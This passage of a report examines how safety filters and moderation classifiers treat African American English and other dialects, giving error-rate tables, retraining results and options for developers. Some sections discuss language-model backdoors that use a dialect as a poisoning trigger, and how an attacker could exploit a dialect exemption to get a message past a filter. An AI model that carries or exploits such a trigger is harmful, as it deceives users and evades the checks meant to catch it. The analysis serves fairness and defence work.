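| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made annotators less likely to think a tweet could offend someone, but only the author's likely race significantly changed their own reactions. The instructions nearly amounted to a request for leniency towards certain words, so some annotators may have been following them. Sap and colleagues add that people may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Whatever the reason, the same tweets received different labels, so a filter trained on one set would treat AAE differently from a filter trained on another.

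The problem appeared in more than one dataset. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and ran them on tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE or in standard English. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the AAE tweets and 6.5% of the standard English ones offensive. Another labelled 17.8% and 8.0% abusive. These tweets had no human labels, so part of the gap could reflect what people were writing about. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

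### The same request in five dialects

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) changed the dialect of prompts for image generators while keeping their content the same. The study used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 prompts, 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless, in five dialects each. It then ran the resulting 23,080 prompts through three text filters: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. The table shows the share of prompts that each filter flagged.

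| Version | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
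| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged 15.58% of harmless prompts in standard English, 43.75% in Chicano English and 32.37% in AAE. The rate stayed flat in Indian English and fell by about half in Jamaican English. OpenAI's filter flagged almost no harmless prompts in any version. It missed 70% of harmful prompts in standard English and slightly more in most dialects, so dialect explains only a small part of its failures.

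LatentGuard's flagging rate for harmless prompts in African American English (AAE) more than doubled, which hurts users who write in that dialect. Kim and colleagues also describe it as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, but a filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts, so that part of the result is an improvement.

Kim and colleagues used typos as a control to test whether any unusual text would confuse a filter. They inserted random typos into the standard English prompts until the prompts differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. They measured this difference with CLIP, a model that represents text as an embedding. Typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by at most 0.4 points, so unusual text alone does not explain its 28-point rise for Chicano English.

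The other two filters did react to typos. Typos matched to AAE raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 3.1 points, out of a total rise of 4.3. Typos matched to Jamaican English lowered the OpenAI filter's detection rate for harmful prompts by 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 points for the dialect itself. These two results are more relevant to backdoor defences because a perplexity filter reacts to unfamiliar text in general.

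No native speakers checked the prompts, and slang may explain some of NSFW-T's errors, as it may in the AAE poisoning experiments. One harmless prompt described a boy doing a jump on a skateboard. In the AAE version, the trick became "sick" and the description ended with "and stuff". NSFW-T's harm score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. When another model translated the dialect prompts back into standard English, their measured toxicity and content hardly changed, so rewriting them in dialect probably didn't make them more harmful.

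The study also tested two safeguards that act during image generation. PromptGuard, which adds learned safety instructions to the prompt, noticeably damaged the images for about 20% of harmless prompts in standard English and 40% to 50% in the dialects, even Indian English. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image while the model is generating it, damaged the images for less than 1% of prompts in standard English and every dialect. The measure is crude because it counts any large drop in how well the image matches the request. Still, the gap suggests that checks on a model's output may be fairer to dialect speakers than checks on their wording.

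### Retraining on balanced data

Adding a little dialect to a filter's training data can remove most of the difference, at least in a simple test. Kim and colleagues trained new classifiers with NSFW-T's architecture on a fixed amount of data and varied the share in standard English. The table shows the average difference in false positive rate between the dialects and standard English, and the lowest accuracy in any group, where a group is either the harmful or the harmless prompts in one variety of English.

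| Training data | Difference in false positive rate | Accuracy, worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% standard English | 11.5 points | 68.2% |
| 99.5% standard English | 5.2 points | 84.6% |
| 99.5% standard English, with every group equally common in each batch | 3.0 points | 90.8% |
| 99% standard English | 0.1 points | 99.5% |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 0 points | 99.95% |

One per cent of this training set is only about 40 prompts across all five dialects. With even fewer dialect prompts, showing them more often during training seemed to help, but results varied so much between runs that the improvement could be due to chance.

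A real filter would probably need much more data, since accuracy near 100% is a sign that the task was easy. The same model wrote the dialect prompts for training and testing, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, which may have made them easy to tell apart. The classifier trained only on standard English also had an average accuracy of 95%, which again hid how badly it performed for the worst-served group.

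Retraining has also worked on the Mandarin used in Taiwan, where some words have different meanings than they do elsewhere. One that means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan often means "wife" in other places. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 3 on about 16,000 prompts from Taiwan. The share of harmful prompts the model missed fell from 43.6% to 6.0%, and its false positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. Changing the threshold could not have reduced both, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

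The figures probably overstate how well the retrained filter works, because its test prompts came from the same pool as its training data. The 0.2% false positive rate means it wrongly flagged one of 532 harmless prompts.

### Too many flags and too little protection

A filter can fail dialect speakers by blocking their harmless messages or by missing abuse written in their dialect. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026), Sabadin, Harding and Kingston argue that both failures happen because filters judge a message by its vocabulary and surface form when they should judge what it does, such as threatening someone or asking a child to keep a secret. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, a company that develops systems of the kind the paper favours, and Harding and Kingston also have roles there.

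They tested five open systems in eleven languages. The harmless test sentences resembled hate speech, for example by quoting it to object to it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing. The table gives the results for three of the languages. Each cell shows the share of harmless sentences flagged, followed by the share of hateful sentences missed.

| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
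|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion weights | 41.3% / 15.0% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 22.7% / 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion weights | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The results support part of the argument. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than native speakers at separating hateful sentences from harmless ones. But the two kinds of error, flagging harmless sentences and missing hateful ones, did not usually affect the same people. The word list, for example, flagged many harmless sentences in English and missed all the hateful ones in Arabic. PolyGuard was the only system that missed unusually many hateful sentences in the language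 where it most often flagged harmless sentences, which was Arabic.

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was much better than the smaller version at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones in nine of the languages, but hardly better in Arabic or Hindi.

The study is limited evidence on dialect because it compared whole languages. Three of the systems were built to judge requests to a chatbot, so hate speech was outside their intended task. Sabadin and colleagues propose a system that judges what a message does, but they didn't test one.

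*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in ten African languages. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other specialised filters mostly flagged harmless ones. These are again separate languages, so the results may not apply to dialects such as Nigerian English. Kim and colleagues provide the best comparison for regional varieties. They found that OpenAI's filter caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian. It caught 27.7% in standard Arabic and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic.

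### What rewriting does to meaning

A service could avoid flagging anyone by rewriting every message in standard English, but this can change what people mean. For example, changing the African American English sentence "He be working" to "He is working" turns a statement about a habit into one about the present moment.

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) had a language model convert exam questions from standard English into African American English (AAE) and back. They report 93.7% semantic equivalence with the originals. If this is the share of questions that kept their meaning, about one in 16 did not. At that rate, a service that rewrote 500 AAE questions into standard English every day would change the meaning of about 30.

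The real rate could be lower, because some of the changes may have happened in the first conversion, which a service wouldn't need. It could also be higher, because all these questions started out in standard English, and a message by an AAE speaker may contain meanings that are harder to translate.

Rewriting might also help some users, because models answered the AAE questions less accurately. For example, GPT-4's accuracy on social science questions fell from 85.3% to 71.1%. A service could show users the rewritten question and let them correct it before the model answers. But dialect speakers would have to do this extra task much more often than other users.

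### Who gets blocked: an invented example

Suppose a service screens messages for style triggers. Of its 100,000 innocent users, 90,000 write in standard English and 10,000 in a dialect. It also has 50 attackers, five of whom write in the dialect. Everyone sends one message, and the filter stops 80% of the attackers in each group. The table compares two cases. In the first, the false positive rate is 1% for everyone, and in the second, it is 1% for standard English and 5% for the dialect.

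| | Standard English | Dialect | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent users | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Attackers stopped | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Innocent users blocked, equal rates | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent users blocked, unequal rates | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Innocent users blocked per attacker stopped, equal rates | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Innocent users blocked per attacker stopped, unequal rates | 25 | 125 | 35 |

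Dialect speakers are 10% of the innocent users, but with unequal false positive rates they are 36% of the innocent users the filter blocks. The overall false positive rate is 1.4%, which would look acceptable in a report that didn't separate the groups.

Attacks are so rare here that the filter blocks far more innocent people than attackers, even at equal rates. The risk also adds up across messages. If mistakes are independent, someone who sends 20 legitimate messages has an 18% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once when the filter wrongly blocks 1% of such messages, and a 64% chance when it blocks 5%. In practice, mistakes would probably be concentrated among people whose writing is furthest from the standard.

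### Options for developers

The quickest remedy is a separate threshold for each dialect. In the invented example, the service could raise the threshold for the dialect until the filter wrongly blocked only 1% of its speakers, 400 fewer people than before. Suppose the filter then stopped two of the five attackers who write in the dialect, instead of four. Keeping the old threshold would stop two more attackers but also block 400 more innocent users, or 200 for each additional attacker stopped.

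Making a filter less sensitive to a dialect seems worthwhile for a trigger filter but is riskier for an abuse filter because, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, it also reduces protection for the dialect's speakers. OpenAI's filter already misses more harm in most of the dialects tested, so a higher threshold would make its main problem worse.

The service would also have to recognise the dialect, and short messages often contain no sign of it. Asking users about their background raises privacy concerns and could increase refusals, since Haq and Saldías found that one model refused users more often when they said they were Black.

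Balanced training data can reduce both kinds of error, as in Taiwan, and the service doesn't need to identify anyone's dialect when it receives a message. A developer could do the same for ONION or a perplexity filter by training the scoring model on more dialect text, though tests of this are hard to find. Clean dialect examples in the chatbot's own fine-tuning data should also make the dialect harder to use as a trigger. The main obstacle is obtaining enough authentic text. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting it without the community's consent could create new privacy risks. The developer would also have to check the answers paired with the text, because Abbas and colleagues used AAE questions with toxic answers as the poison in their experiment.

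Reporting errors separately for each dialect takes little effort and shows whether a developer's remedy works. The report should include both false positives and missed harm. In four of the five systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested, Hindi had the fewest false positives of any language. It would have looked the best treated if they had not also counted the hateful sentences that the systems missed.

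Small samples can make a filter's error rates appear to differ between dialects when they don't. If the true error rate is 10% in each of ten dialects and the tester uses 100 messages per dialect, the best and worst results will differ by about 9 points on average by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that detecting one dialect with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest takes about 200 messages per dialect, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. A developer needs that many harmless messages to compare false positives, and the same number of harmful ones to compare missed harm.

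For backdoors, a developer can also test the model instead of screening its users. The paired-style audit described earlier checks for bad answers to prompts in a dialect, and it blocks nobody. If it finds a trigger, the developer can repair or reject the model before release. This is the fairest option for dialect speakers, but its results cover only the styles tested, and it can't replace a filter meant to stop harmful requests.

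### If a dialect is exempt, attackers can use it

The main objection to exempting a dialect from screening is that attackers would learn about the exemption and choose that dialect as their trigger. The AAE poisoning experiments suggest this is possible. In the earlier example of a poisoned model that drafts replies to support tickets, an attacker could get a ticket past the filter by writing it in AAE.

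Screening wouldn't solve this problem, however, because nothing in the style distinguishes the attacker's ticket from AAE speakers' messages. A filter strict enough to block the ticket would probably also block most AAE speakers.

A developer who exempts users' messages in African American English (AAE) from style-based defences can still test the model with AAE prompts, search the training data for AAE questions with suspicious answers, and scan the model's replies for unexpected links or abuse. These checks don't depend on who wrote the message. The exemption also makes testing easier to plan, because the tester knows which styles would most attract an attacker and can test those with larger samples.

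This reply only works if the developer actually carries out those checks, in the exempt dialect as well as in standard English.
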